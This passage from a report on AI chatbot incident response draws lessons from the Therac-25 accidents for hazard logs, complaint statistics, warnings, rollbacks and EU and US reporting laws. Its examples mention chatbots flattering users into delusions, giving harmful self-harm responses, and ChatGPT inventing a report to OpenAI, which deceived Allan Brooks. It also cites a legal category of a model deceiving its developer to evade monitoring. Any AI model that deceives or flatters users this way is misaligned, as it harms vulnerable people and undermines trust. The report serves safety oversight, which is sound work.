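Physicists in Ontario heard about the Hamilton injury from one another, although AECL had left it out of its notice to users. According to Rose, none of them knew about the earlier injury in Georgia. After the first Yakima injury, physicists at Therac-25 sites in both countries began to compare notes by phone and memo. They had little information, and Still told Rose that they were "all flying blind". News of the Tyler accidents later spread informally to Therac-20 users, which led Frank Borger to look for the same bug in his own machine.

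In August 1986, physicists from Therac-25 sites met in Seattle at the annual conference of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine and learned about one another's accidents in detail, including the one in Georgia. They also compared the protections they had added or planned. The Vancouver clinic had installed an interlock that checked the current in the electron gun. AECL called it redundant, but the users disagreed. Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto had not yet treated anyone with its Therac-25 and had decided to fit a pulse monitor like the one that later passed David Judd's tests at Yakima.

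The users then started a newsletter that autumn. In the first issue, Still described eight major problems with his machine and asked whether its safety relied too much on software interlocks. The December issue discussed "phantom tables", stored values that the software could use without the operator's knowledge. Two months later the FDA listed the use of phantom tables at low doses among the machine's defects. The users had already been discussing a part of the software that the FDA found defective, though nothing shows that the FDA learned of it from the newsletter.

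After the sixth overdose, the physicists pressed AECL for a meeting, and in March 1987 they flew to Toronto at their hospitals' expense. Regulators from both countries attended. Each physicist described what had happened at his hospital, so the group could review all six accidents together. They agreed that the machine needed hardware protection whatever AECL did to the software, and gave the company a list of changes in order of priority. Gordon Symonds, the Canadian regulator, said the users, regulators and manufacturer reached a consensus in one day.

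The users did not get everything they wanted. Leveson and Turner report that AECL refused to release its source code. Its quality assurance manager said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but could not name them. By July, AECL had added three of the users' hardware requests to its repair plan. Rose writes that the plan included the pulse monitor the physicists had insisted on, but Leveson and Turner write that AECL offered a fixed chamber with this kind of monitoring only as an option.

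The physicists found the pattern, but the Seattle meeting came 14 months after the first overdose, when the machine had already injured five people. The meeting did not prevent the sixth overdose, because AECL had not yet installed its repairs. The physicists also had unusual advantages. They belonged to a small profession, used the same machine, met every year and had employers who would pay for flights. People harmed by a chatbot have at best a support group, so the company has to compare their complaints for them.

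### One hazard log for the whole company

In an AI company, a customer may write to support, a bereaved family's lawyer to the legal department, and a researcher to the safety team, while engineers notice odd behaviour themselves. AECL apparently never told its engineers about the Georgia lawsuit. A company can avoid this by having all four departments record what they learn in one hazard log, using the same fields. If lawyers worry that someone suing the company could demand the log, they can leave out their advice and enter only the allegation, with the harm, the date and the model version. Leveson and Turner expected hazard logging to pay for itself through lower insurance rates and reasonable settlements, though they gave no figures.

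*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a small working example. Clinicians who used Hyperscribe, an AI tool built into a medical records system, left 107 comments between September and December 2025. The project team linked each comment to an internal investigation record and categorized the outcome. One category covered complex problems that needed longer research, such as data from different patients getting mixed up for no clear reason. Another, "customer education", covered cases where the system had worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. A hazard log should count these cases too, because ten clinicians with the same mistaken expectation may mean that the design is dangerous.

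Staff should group entries by harm first and by model version second. Grouping by supposed cause may separate complaints that belong together. AECL seems to have thought of the Hamilton accident as a switch failure, but an entry reading "burn to the hip during treatment" would have matched the letter from Yakima. Staff can then group by version to see whether a harm became more common after an update.

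Software can suggest how to group complaints, but someone has to read the ones it leaves out. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined doctors' comments on a tool that writes up medical appointments. The first automatic sorting treated 148 of the 467 comments as noise, although some of these clearly described safety problems. The groups became clearer after the researchers removed comments on matters such as formatting.

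They also found a group of comments about sleep medicine that made up 17% of the safety-related comments, apparently because one sleep specialist had written so many. A hazard log should therefore count the people who complain as well as the complaints. A low number of complaints doesn't mean problems are rare, either, since 415 of the 470 doctors sent no comments, and some may have corrected the errors they found without reporting them. Dai and colleagues treat their results as signals that problems exist, not as measurements of how common they are.

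AECL's assurances to Yakima and Tyler that there had been no other cases show why a company needs a rule about searching. Nobody should say "no other cases" to a customer, a regulator or a colleague until they have searched the log for:

- the harm, in the words an ordinary person might use;
- what the system did, whether or not it hurt anyone;
- every version that shares the relevant model, memory or tools;
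- closed complaints and entries with an unknown cause.

For C-0412, the reviewer would search for "tablets", "came off" and "hasn't slept" as well as "medication". Suppose the search finds two earlier complaints, one of which a support agent had closed as a general medical question. The reviewer still doesn't know whether the assistant caused the harm reported in any of the three, but can no longer call the sister's complaint the only one.

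### Three complaints in one month

Next, staff need to know whether they have more complaints than they should expect. Suppose a company usually gets one complaint every two months that its assistant encouraged someone to stop taking medicine, and then three arrive in March. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady average rate of λ a month, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k complaints in a month:

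P(k) = λ^k e^(-λ) / k!

Here λ is 0.5. The chance of three or more is 1 minus the chance of none, one or two:

P(3 or more) = 1 - e^(-0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 0.014

The company would see a month like this by chance about 1.4% of the time. That is a good reason to read the three complaints together, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the company repeats the check. If it checks one kind of harm every month for a year, it has a 16% chance of at least one false alarm. If it tracks 200 kinds of harm with similar averages, it should expect about three false alarms every month. That is manageable if each alarm only requires an hour of reading.

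The expected number also goes out of date. If twice as many people now use the assistant, the company should expect one complaint a month, and the chance of three or more rises to 8%. For deaths and other severe harms, staff should not wait for complaints to accumulate. As the Kennestone example showed, one report of something supposedly impossible can be strong evidence.

### Complaints about one model version

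A company may not know how many people used each version, especially if deployers run it. It can still compare the mix of complaints, using a method from drug safety called the proportional reporting ratio. In this invented example, version B is the newest model:

| | Self-harm complaints | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Other versions | 60 | 12,000 | 0.5% |

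The ratio is 4 (2% divided by 0.5%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 6.0. A difference this large is unlikely to be random variation.

But the ratio depends on what else people complain about. If version B also crashed often and drew 8,000 complaints in all, the same 40 would be 0.5% of them. The ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though just as many people had reported self-harm. So staff should also look at the number of self-harm complaints.

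Neither calculation identifies a cause. Version B may give worse answers, or the company may have offered it to younger users. The calculations also don't give the true rate of harm, because nobody knows how many injured people didn't report their injuries. They can't separate a change in the product from the effect of publicity either. If 30 of the 40 complaints came in the week after a newspaper reported a suicide, then without those 30, version B's share would be 10 in 1,970, and the ratio would be about 1.

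Staff shouldn't discard the 30, though, since the article may have helped people recognise what had happened to them. Each record lists the date of the harm separately from the date of the complaint, so staff can check whether the injuries began after version B's release.

If the company does know how much people use each version, it can compare each version's share of complaints with its share of use. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of comparison between a group's share of reports and its share of the population. Suppose version B accounts for 10% of use but 40% of self-harm complaints, four times its share. Its users may be more likely to complain. But if they file at most twice as many complaints per injury as users in general, their risk of injury is still at least twice the average (4 / 2).

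Staff can also repeat the test after every new report, and the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group stays below a limit they choose in advance. Dai and colleagues tried it on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a limit of 10%, two versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 and 69 reports, in late March 2021. The researchers did this in hindsight, knowing to look at myocarditis because doctors had already published cases, and they had to assume how much false reporting could differ between groups.

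### More harm or more use

The number of complaints a company receives is the product of three quantities:

complaints = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that people report

Complaints to a company could double because its product has become more dangerous, it has twice as many users, or a newspaper story has prompted more people to complain. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes by independently estimating harm and exposure (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur) for two periods.

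Their main example is conversations in which people in the United States seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that the number of these conversations tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew more slowly, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. On these figures, conversations became safer on average even though 1.6 million more of them included a bad response.

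Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing and harm per exposure is falling. They call a harm "escalating" if both are growing, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces more danger, and "receding" if neither is getting worse. When they allowed for rough errors in the estimates, the probability of "mitigating" was only 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

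Even that may be too confident. The estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers applied to every chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may behave differently. OpenAI had measured bad responses in deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. A bad response also doesn't always cause an injury. A company can make better estimates for its own product, because it can count conversations directly and have reviewers grade a sample.

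### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a permanent system in which people affected by a particular AI product report their experiences and an administrator combines the reports over time. Certain results lead to action, such as going back to an earlier version. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer knows when it changed the model and can repair it, but can also ignore the results. An outside body can't repair the model, but it can go to the press or to court.

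The best evidence for the proposal comes from other fields. The US vaccine reporting system is used to detect side effects that appear unusually often, and has revealed several that mattered to doctors. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. According to the proposal, no enforcement or legislation is known to have resulted from patterns in those complaints, although academics have found worrying ones. An AI company that answers every complaint politely but never compares them can likewise expect no action to result from any patterns in them.

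Nobody yet runs a mainstream system of this kind for AI, so its benefits there are unproven. Organised campaigns could flood it with false reports, and many injured people would never hear of it. Outside bodies often depend on grants and may have to close. A developer therefore has reason to start with its own hazard log, since it already has the complaints and the staff.

Public posts can supplement the log. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or becoming emotionally attached to it began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The study's monitoring method could have detected the increase by October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

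However, they designed the method after the fact, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. People also post about what they find novel or moving, so the number of posts does not measure how many people use ChatGPT in these ways or how many it harms. But an early increase in such posts would have given OpenAI a reason to look for related complaints.

### Sharing with deployers and public databases

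Deployers that forward complaints to the developer should also tell it how much people use the product. Ten complaints from a clinic with a thousand AI-written notes are more worrying than ten from a hospital group with a million. The developer should tell each deployer how many similar complaints it has received from elsewhere, without naming anyone. The contract should require both, because a deployer may not want to disclose its problems and a developer may not want to worry its customers.

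Neither of them receives complaints about rival models. Public databases can partly fill this gap. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. Both rely mainly on news reports, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that this favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or private harm.

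Counts from these databases can also mislead. For the suicide and self-harm example, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. An automated count of the harms described in them rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, almost entirely because two of the later entries each summarised a very large number of cases. After the researchers removed duplicates and summaries from the OECD monitor's results, one person remained for 2024 and four for 2025.

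Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, hoped to get more out of such data by borrowing from epidemic control, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. They sort each kind of harm into one of six phases:

1. No known cases
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. Common and uncontrolled
5. Common but controlled
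6. Rare and controlled

They tested this on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing such cars to report every collision. The phases they derived from the AI Incident Database matched those from the mandatory reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is a score of 0.062 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the database, is a co-author, so the finding does not come from people hostile to the database.

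Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who know the technology should choose the phase and treat the data as one input. As an example, they read the database's reports and picked out three turning points in California. They already knew the history, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. For deepfakes, they had no official count to check against and had to use judgement to choose the label. Their full scheme classed deepfakes as controlled, but they chose "uncontrolled" because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the underlying risk.

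A company should therefore search the public databases when it receives a serious complaint, and treat a match as a reason to investigate. If it finds no match, it has learned very little, because most complaints never reach a newspaper. It can make the databases more useful by submitting cases from its own log, with the complainant's permission and without personal details.

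## Replying, warning other users and limiting the system

An investigation can take weeks, and people keep using the system in the meantime. Before it knows the cause, the company has to decide what to tell the person who complained, whether to warn others, and whether to restrict the system. AECL faced these decisions repeatedly, and its notices to hospitals show several ways to get them wrong.

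### The August 1985 letter

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL sent four American users a letter that sensibly told them to check the turntable and to stop treatment if the console showed an "H-tilt" message with an incorrect dose. But the letter did not mention the injury, so an operator could not tell whether skipping the check might seriously injure a patient or only spoil a treatment.

AECL then lifted the precaution too early. Leveson and Turner report that after modifying the machines, AECL told users to return to normal procedures, although it had not established that a switch had caused the accident. The first Yakima overdose came about three months after the repair. In January 1987, after the second, AECL again asked users to check the turntable by eye. If the counter defect caused the earlier hip injuries, keeping the check might have prevented the first Yakima overdose. A company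 that adopts a precaution because it doesn't know the cause of an accident should keep it until investigators have confirmed the cause or tested a safeguard that works whatever the cause.

### The request to remove "proceed"

After Hamilton, Gordon Symonds listed four changes the Therac-25 needed to meet the minimum requirements of Canada's radiation law, including a full stop after any dose-rate fault. AECL's substitute was to allow three retries instead of five. This would have made no difference at Tyler in March 1986 or at Yakima in January 1987, because each operator pressed "P" only once.

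A full stop might have helped both patients. Ray Cox was getting up from the table when the operator pressed "P", and he would probably have reached the door before she could reset the machine and re-enter his prescription. AECL estimated that each of the two attempts at Yakima delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so stopping after the first would have halved the dose. Both men would still have been injured, and the first dose alone might have killed Cox.

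The change would have meant 40 resets for a clinic with 40 dose-rate faults in a day. But it would have limited the damage regardless of what caused the wrong dose, so it was a good measure to take while the cause was unknown.

In June 1986, in its first repair plan after the Tyler accidents, AECL proposed suspending treatment for all 64 numbered malfunctions. It later tried to keep the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt faults, but agreed not to on 22 December, after the FDA objected. The Yakima machine still had the old software when it injured its second patient less than four weeks later.

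### The cursor-key letter

In a letter dated 15 April 1986 with the subject "change in operating procedures", AECL told users to disable the cursor-up key. AECL said that anyone who made a typing mistake would then have to reset the machine and enter the whole prescription again, but did not explain the danger to patients.

On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and told AECL to notify purchasers again. The FDA's *Notification of Defects or Failure to Comply* (1973) requires the maker of a defective radiation product to describe the defect, explain the hazard in nontechnical terms, and tell people how to use the product until it is repaired. AECL had done only the last of these. The rule also requires the envelope to carry a warning in a red rectangle and contain no advertising.

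AECL promptly sent a new notice. No later overdose is known to have involved the editing defect, so disabling the key may have been enough to prevent another. But an operator who knew only that working without the key was inconvenient had a reason to put it back.

### The stop-use advice of February 1987

Nine days after the second Yakima overdose, AECL phoned users with detailed instructions for avoiding the counter defect. The FDA decided that the machine was too dangerous even if hospitals followed them. On 10 February it asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until AECL had completed FDA-approved repairs. A hospital could still treat someone if "the need for an individual patient treatment outweighs the potential risk", but only with extreme caution.

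Canada's regulator also told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine. If hospitals had to continue, AECL was to explain how to operate it safely, or tell them if it could not guarantee safety. Leveson and Turner write that AECL sent its letters on 20 February, 34 days after the accident, and that the advice was to last until August. In May the FDA classified the recall as Class I, the category for products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm.

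Yakima had already stopped using its machine. Regulators had hesitated to demand earlier that hospitals stop because, as Symonds told Rose, saying "don't use the machine" meant telling a patient "you can't have your treatment". David Judd recalled that at the March meeting, Canadian users wanted the machine running as quickly as possible, while American users wanted more changes first. The hospital in Tyler sent its machine back for a refund.

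### Comparing the harm of stopping and continuing

Symonds's objection can be tested with rough numbers. The table covers the six months of the stop-use advice and counts only deaths.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Overdoses if nothing changes | 1.8 | Six in the 19.5 months to January 1987 |
| Share that kill the patient | One half | Three of the six patients |
| Patients due for treatment | 1,375 | Assumed: all eleven machines as busy as Tyler's, which treated 500 people in two years |
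| Patients with no good alternative | 10% | Assumed |
| Survival those patients lose without the machine | 2 percentage points | Assumed |
| Overdoses that a warning and extra checks prevent | One half | Assumed |

If every hospital stopped completely, the expected number of deaths from lost treatment would be 1,375 × 0.10 × 0.02, or about 2.8. The other policies follow from the same inputs:

| Policy | Deaths from overdoses | Deaths from lost treatment | Total |
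|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Continue with a warning and checks | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stop completely | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Stop, except for patients with no alternative | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

On these assumptions, a complete stop would have caused more deaths than the machine did, and the FDA's exception was the best policy. A warning would also have nearly halved the deaths, with almost no downside.

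The ranking depends heavily on how well other machines could replace the Therac-25. If moving elsewhere lowered the survival rate of the remaining 90% of patients by just a tenth of a percentage point, about 1.2 more people would die, and continuing with checks would be better than stopping. Counting serious burns as well as deaths would strengthen the case for stopping. A regulator could improve the estimate by asking each hospital how many of its patients could be treated elsewhere.

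An AI company can compare its options in the same way. It usually knows how many people use a feature, and it can ask deployers what they would do without it. The rate of harm will be much less certain, so the company should try a high and a low estimate and see whether its choice changes.

### What to put in a reply

The person who complained needs an answer before the company has one to give. A first reply should therefore cover four things:

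- **What the company received**, with enough detail to show that someone read it. Allan Brooks's replies from OpenAI failed this test.
- **Who is examining it**, with a name and a way to reach them. In its letter to Yakima, AECL named only a committee.
- **What nobody knows yet**, including whether the system was responsible. After Hamilton, AECL admitted its doubts to the FDA but not to the hospitals.
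- **When the company will write again**, even if it has nothing new to report by then.

If someone may be in danger, advice on what to do now comes before all of these. For the sister in C-0412, the duty reviewer might phone and then send this the same evening:

> You told us that your brother stopped taking his tablets, that he says our assistant agreed with him, and that he hasn't slept since Thursday. Please contact his doctor or pharmacist now, because stopping some medicines suddenly can be dangerous. If he or his daughter may be at immediate risk, call the emergency services. We don't yet know what the assistant told him or whether it affected his decision. Ruth Palmer, a safety reviewer, is examining your report and will write to you by 6 p.m. tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing more. You can reach her on the number below. Your reference is C-0412.

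In the reply, the company reveals nothing about the brother's account and admits no fault. The phrase "we haven't ruled it out" is worth keeping, though a lawyer might want to delete it, because it is true and the sister might otherwise assume that the company had found nothing wrong.

### What to put in a warning

A warning goes to people who have not complained and may be busy, so it has to be shorter. It should describe the harm, the conditions in which it may happen, and what to do. On 15 April 1986 AECL already knew enough to write:

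> The Therac-25 has given two patients at one hospital massive overdoses. We measured 25,000 rads when we reproduced the fault. The fault can happen when an operator quickly changes the treatment mode with the up-arrow key. The console may show "Malfunction 54" and a dose much too low. Disable the up-arrow key today. If you see this message, do not press "P". Go to the patient at once. We do not yet know whether anything else can cause the fault.

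The instruction about "Malfunction 54" might have mattered most. Operators had learned to press "P" when that message appeared for other reasons, and the real letter contained no instruction to stop doing so.

An AI company can write to deployers in the same form. If C-0412 and two earlier complaints match, it might tell them that three people reportedly stopped taking prescribed medicine after talking to the assistant and that the cause is unknown, and advise them to check recent conversations about medication. It should name the model versions involved and leave out anything that could identify the complainants.

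### When the evidence is strong enough

The FDA's *Public Notification of Emerging Postmarket Medical Device Signals* (2016) describes how the agency decides how early to warn the public about a medical device. The FDA plans to assess the need for a public notice within 30 days of receiving the information behind a signal. It considers the severity of the harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, the alternatives, how long a full assessment will take, and whether a notice might lead patients to give up treatment they still need. The notice must make clear what the FDA knows and doesn't know. If staff decide against a notice, they reconsider within 30 days of receiving substantial new information.

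A committee of clinical research professionals opposed the draft guidance because it feared that patients would give up beneficial devices over unconfirmed signals (ACRP, *Public Notification of Emerging Postmarket Medical Device Signals*, 2016). Patient and consumer groups replied that the delay between an early signal and proof was itself "a serious problem" (MD+DI, *Despite Device Industry Pushback, FDA Finalizes Emerging Signals Guidance*). The final guidance excludes unconfirmed information and generally requires credible scientific evidence of a causal link.

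The FDA has since started publishing some warnings earlier. According to its *What is an Early Alert?*, it now announces potentially high-risk corrections and removals before deciding whether they legally count as recalls. It began with a pilot in November 2024 and extended the practice to all devices in September 2025. These alerts follow action by a manufacturer, so they don't help when the company refuses to believe there is a problem.

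An AI company should use a similarly high threshold before warning hundreds of millions of users, and a much lower one for deployers, who can look for more cases and are less likely to panic. When someone asks directly about similar complaints, the company should disclose them without applying any threshold. When Yakima asked AECL about a burn, AECL could have told it about Hamilton without alarming the public.

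### Measures short of suspension

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, recommends that developers be able to quickly restrict a model for some users or functions. A company can combine these restrictions with notices to users, and can usually start with the narrowest restriction likely to prevent the harm.

A **notice** is the quickest measure and leaves the system unchanged. It suits a danger that users can avoid once they know about it. It is a poor way to protect delusional users, who may trust the chatbot more than the company.

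**Disabling a feature**, such as stored memory or an agent's power to make payments, makes sense when the failure depends on that feature. If the cause is unknown, the company can block the harmful result instead. For C-0412, a filter that catches answers encouraging people to stop prescribed medicine could work whether the fault lies in the model, the memory or the deployer's instructions. The filter would miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones, so staff should check samples of what it lets through and what it blocks.

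**Limits for people at risk** leave the product unchanged for everyone else. The company might shorten sessions or reset long conversations for users who show signs of a crisis. To do this, it has to infer who is ill, which intrudes on users' privacy, and it will sometimes be wrong. It may be unable to identify people who reach the model through another company's app. It is often easier to restrict a function for everyone except customers the company has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

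**Returning to an earlier version** may help if complaints began after an update, but the earlier version may have the same fault, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, and the company loses any safety improvements made since. Investigators should run the recorded conversation on the old version before restoring it. *Deployment Corrections* allows for withdrawing several versions at once if there isn't time for this test.

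**Suspension** makes sense when the possible harm is grave and no narrower measure will stop it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, but few customers depended on either. *Deployment Corrections* warns that companies may become less willing to suspend a model as more products rely on it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission may be able to overrule them, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models include recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

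These measures, apart from the notice, work only if the company controls the running system, because it can't reliably restrict a model that people have downloaded.

Companies also need to prepare to limit a system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says the field still has to develop detailed plans for responses such as returning to a known-safe version. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, calls the technical ability to contain an AI incident "nascent". The chip maker NVIDIA proposes regular drills in a passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A useful drill would have the person on duty at 3 a.m. on a Sunday restore an earlier version without waiting for an executive's permission.

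### The case against acting early

Most early complaints will not reveal a serious fault, so a company that restricts its product after each one will often remove something useful for no benefit. A person who can't afford a doctor may rely on a chatbot to learn that two medicines are dangerous together. If the company responds to C-0412 by blocking all questions about medicine, that person may come to harm, and the company is unlikely to receive a complaint about an answer the chatbot never gave. Users would also learn to ignore frequent warnings.

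Some people depend on the system emotionally. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its companion chatbots, and *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites research in which users described the change as equivalent to their companion's death. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users of the Soulmate app held digital funerals after it closed, and argues that even safety measures can cause further harm if companies introduce them carelessly. Returning to an earlier model can also upset users because, as *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) points out, the model's behaviour is part of how they recognise a companion.

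This distress is real, but the evidence comes largely from people who chose to post online, so it can't show how common or lasting the harm is. Protests also don't reliably show whether a restriction was wrong. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the backlash led it to restore the model temporarily for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The people most attached to a harmful product may therefore defend it most strongly.

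A company can reduce the shock by explaining the change, letting users save their conversations, and giving them time to adjust if the danger allows. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies face few expectations to do any of this when they withdraw a companion.

A hasty change can also introduce a new fault. In April 1987 the FDA found that AECL had confused "high" and "low" signals in its description of the new turntable interlock. An engineer who followed the description could have built a safety device that worked backwards. The FDA had already told AECL to test the software rigorously after every modification. An AI company that rewrites its chatbot's instructions overnight should at least test the new ones on ordinary conversations and on conversations with people in crisis. A chatbot told to avoid the subject of suicide may stop answering someone who has just mentioned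 it. If there is no time for these tests, switching off a feature is usually safer than rewriting it.

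## Reporting to authorities and auditing the process

Almost everything this report has recommended so far is voluntary. At the end of 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York plainly requires a company to investigate a complaint just because someone alleges serious harm. Several require companies to report incidents to a government, but usually only once a company has reason to think its own system was involved.

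An invented complaint shows how much this leaves out. A woman writes to a large AI developer about her husband, a 41-year-old accountant with no history of mental illness. Every night for six weeks he talked to the company's chatbot, which agreed that his colleagues were hiding messages for him in spreadsheets. He has now spent nine days in a psychiatric ward. He never mentioned suicide. Suppose the developer and its model are large enough to be covered by every law below, and the couple live where each law applies.

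### Competing definitions of an incident

The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, so the wife's email would be enough. The OECD's definition requires that an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

The EU AI Act defines a narrower category, the "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

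- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses don't count.

California uses the term "critical safety incident" for something much rarer. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, it means one of the following:

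- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

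A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Only the last kind of critical safety incident can occur before any harm is done. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some of the categories to events that "actually result in harm".

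These definitions lead to very different answers about the accountant. They also differ in how much a company has to know. An allegation is enough for the database, but the EU definition requires someone to connect the chatbot to the illness.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text of the provision, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and AI built into some regulated products. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than:

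- **2 days** after becoming aware of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law;
- **10 days** after becoming aware of an incident involving a death;
- **15 days** after becoming aware of any other serious incident.

It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The weakness is that an event counts as a serious incident only if the system led to the harm, so a company that has convinced itself its system was not responsible can argue that it never became aware of such an incident. AECL could have made this argument about the first Yakima injury. The wording for deaths is stricter, because the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship.

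Article 73 does not yet apply in practice. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, the developer would not have to report the accountant's illness under Article 73, because an ordinary chatbot for the public is not a high-risk system. If he had been using a high-risk system, such as an AI tutor that grades students' work, the developer would probably have to report within 15 days. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) writes that the Commission's draft guidance counts conditions that require a hospital stay as serious harm to health. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, reads the draft as describing a broad duty to report.

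The maker of a modern Therac-25 that used AI would not report radiation burns under Article 73 either. For AI in medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries fall under medical-device law.

### The EU code of practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article doesn't set a deadline in days, but the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) does. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply, and the Commission and the EU's AI Board consider it adequate for this purpose, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

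Of the rules considered here, only the code would require the developer to report the accountant's illness. It covers serious harm to a person's health, "mental and/or physical", and the company must report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. Even without proof, it must report if it suspects a causal relationship "with reasonable likelihood". A transcript in which the chatbot repeatedly agrees with a delusion would make that suspicion hard to avoid.

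The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the company's response. Until the company resolves the incident, it sends an update at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report that includes a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

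The code also requires signatories to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents, either to the company or to the authorities. A company would struggle to argue that it had done this if its support software answered the wife with a link to a help page.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not cover every user who seems about to hurt someone. The state can seek up to $1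 million per violation from the largest developers.

The accountant's case doesn't qualify. Nobody tampered with the model's weights, the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold, and the chatbot deceived a user rather than its developer. Allan Brooks's case wouldn't qualify either, because when ChatGPT invented a report to OpenAI, it deceived Brooks rather than the company. The act doesn't define loss of control. A lawyer might argue that the term covers a chatbot that encourages delusions, but the other categories suggest that lawmakers meant something else.

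Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public can also report confidentially. The wife would have to explain why her husband's illness qualifies as a critical safety incident, but it doesn't qualify. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review hers. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but it doesn't require them to answer.

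New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the accountant's developer would not have to report in New York either. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by putting off its final conclusion.

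The RAISE Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. Only the state can sue under the act, and a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

### Laws on companion chatbots

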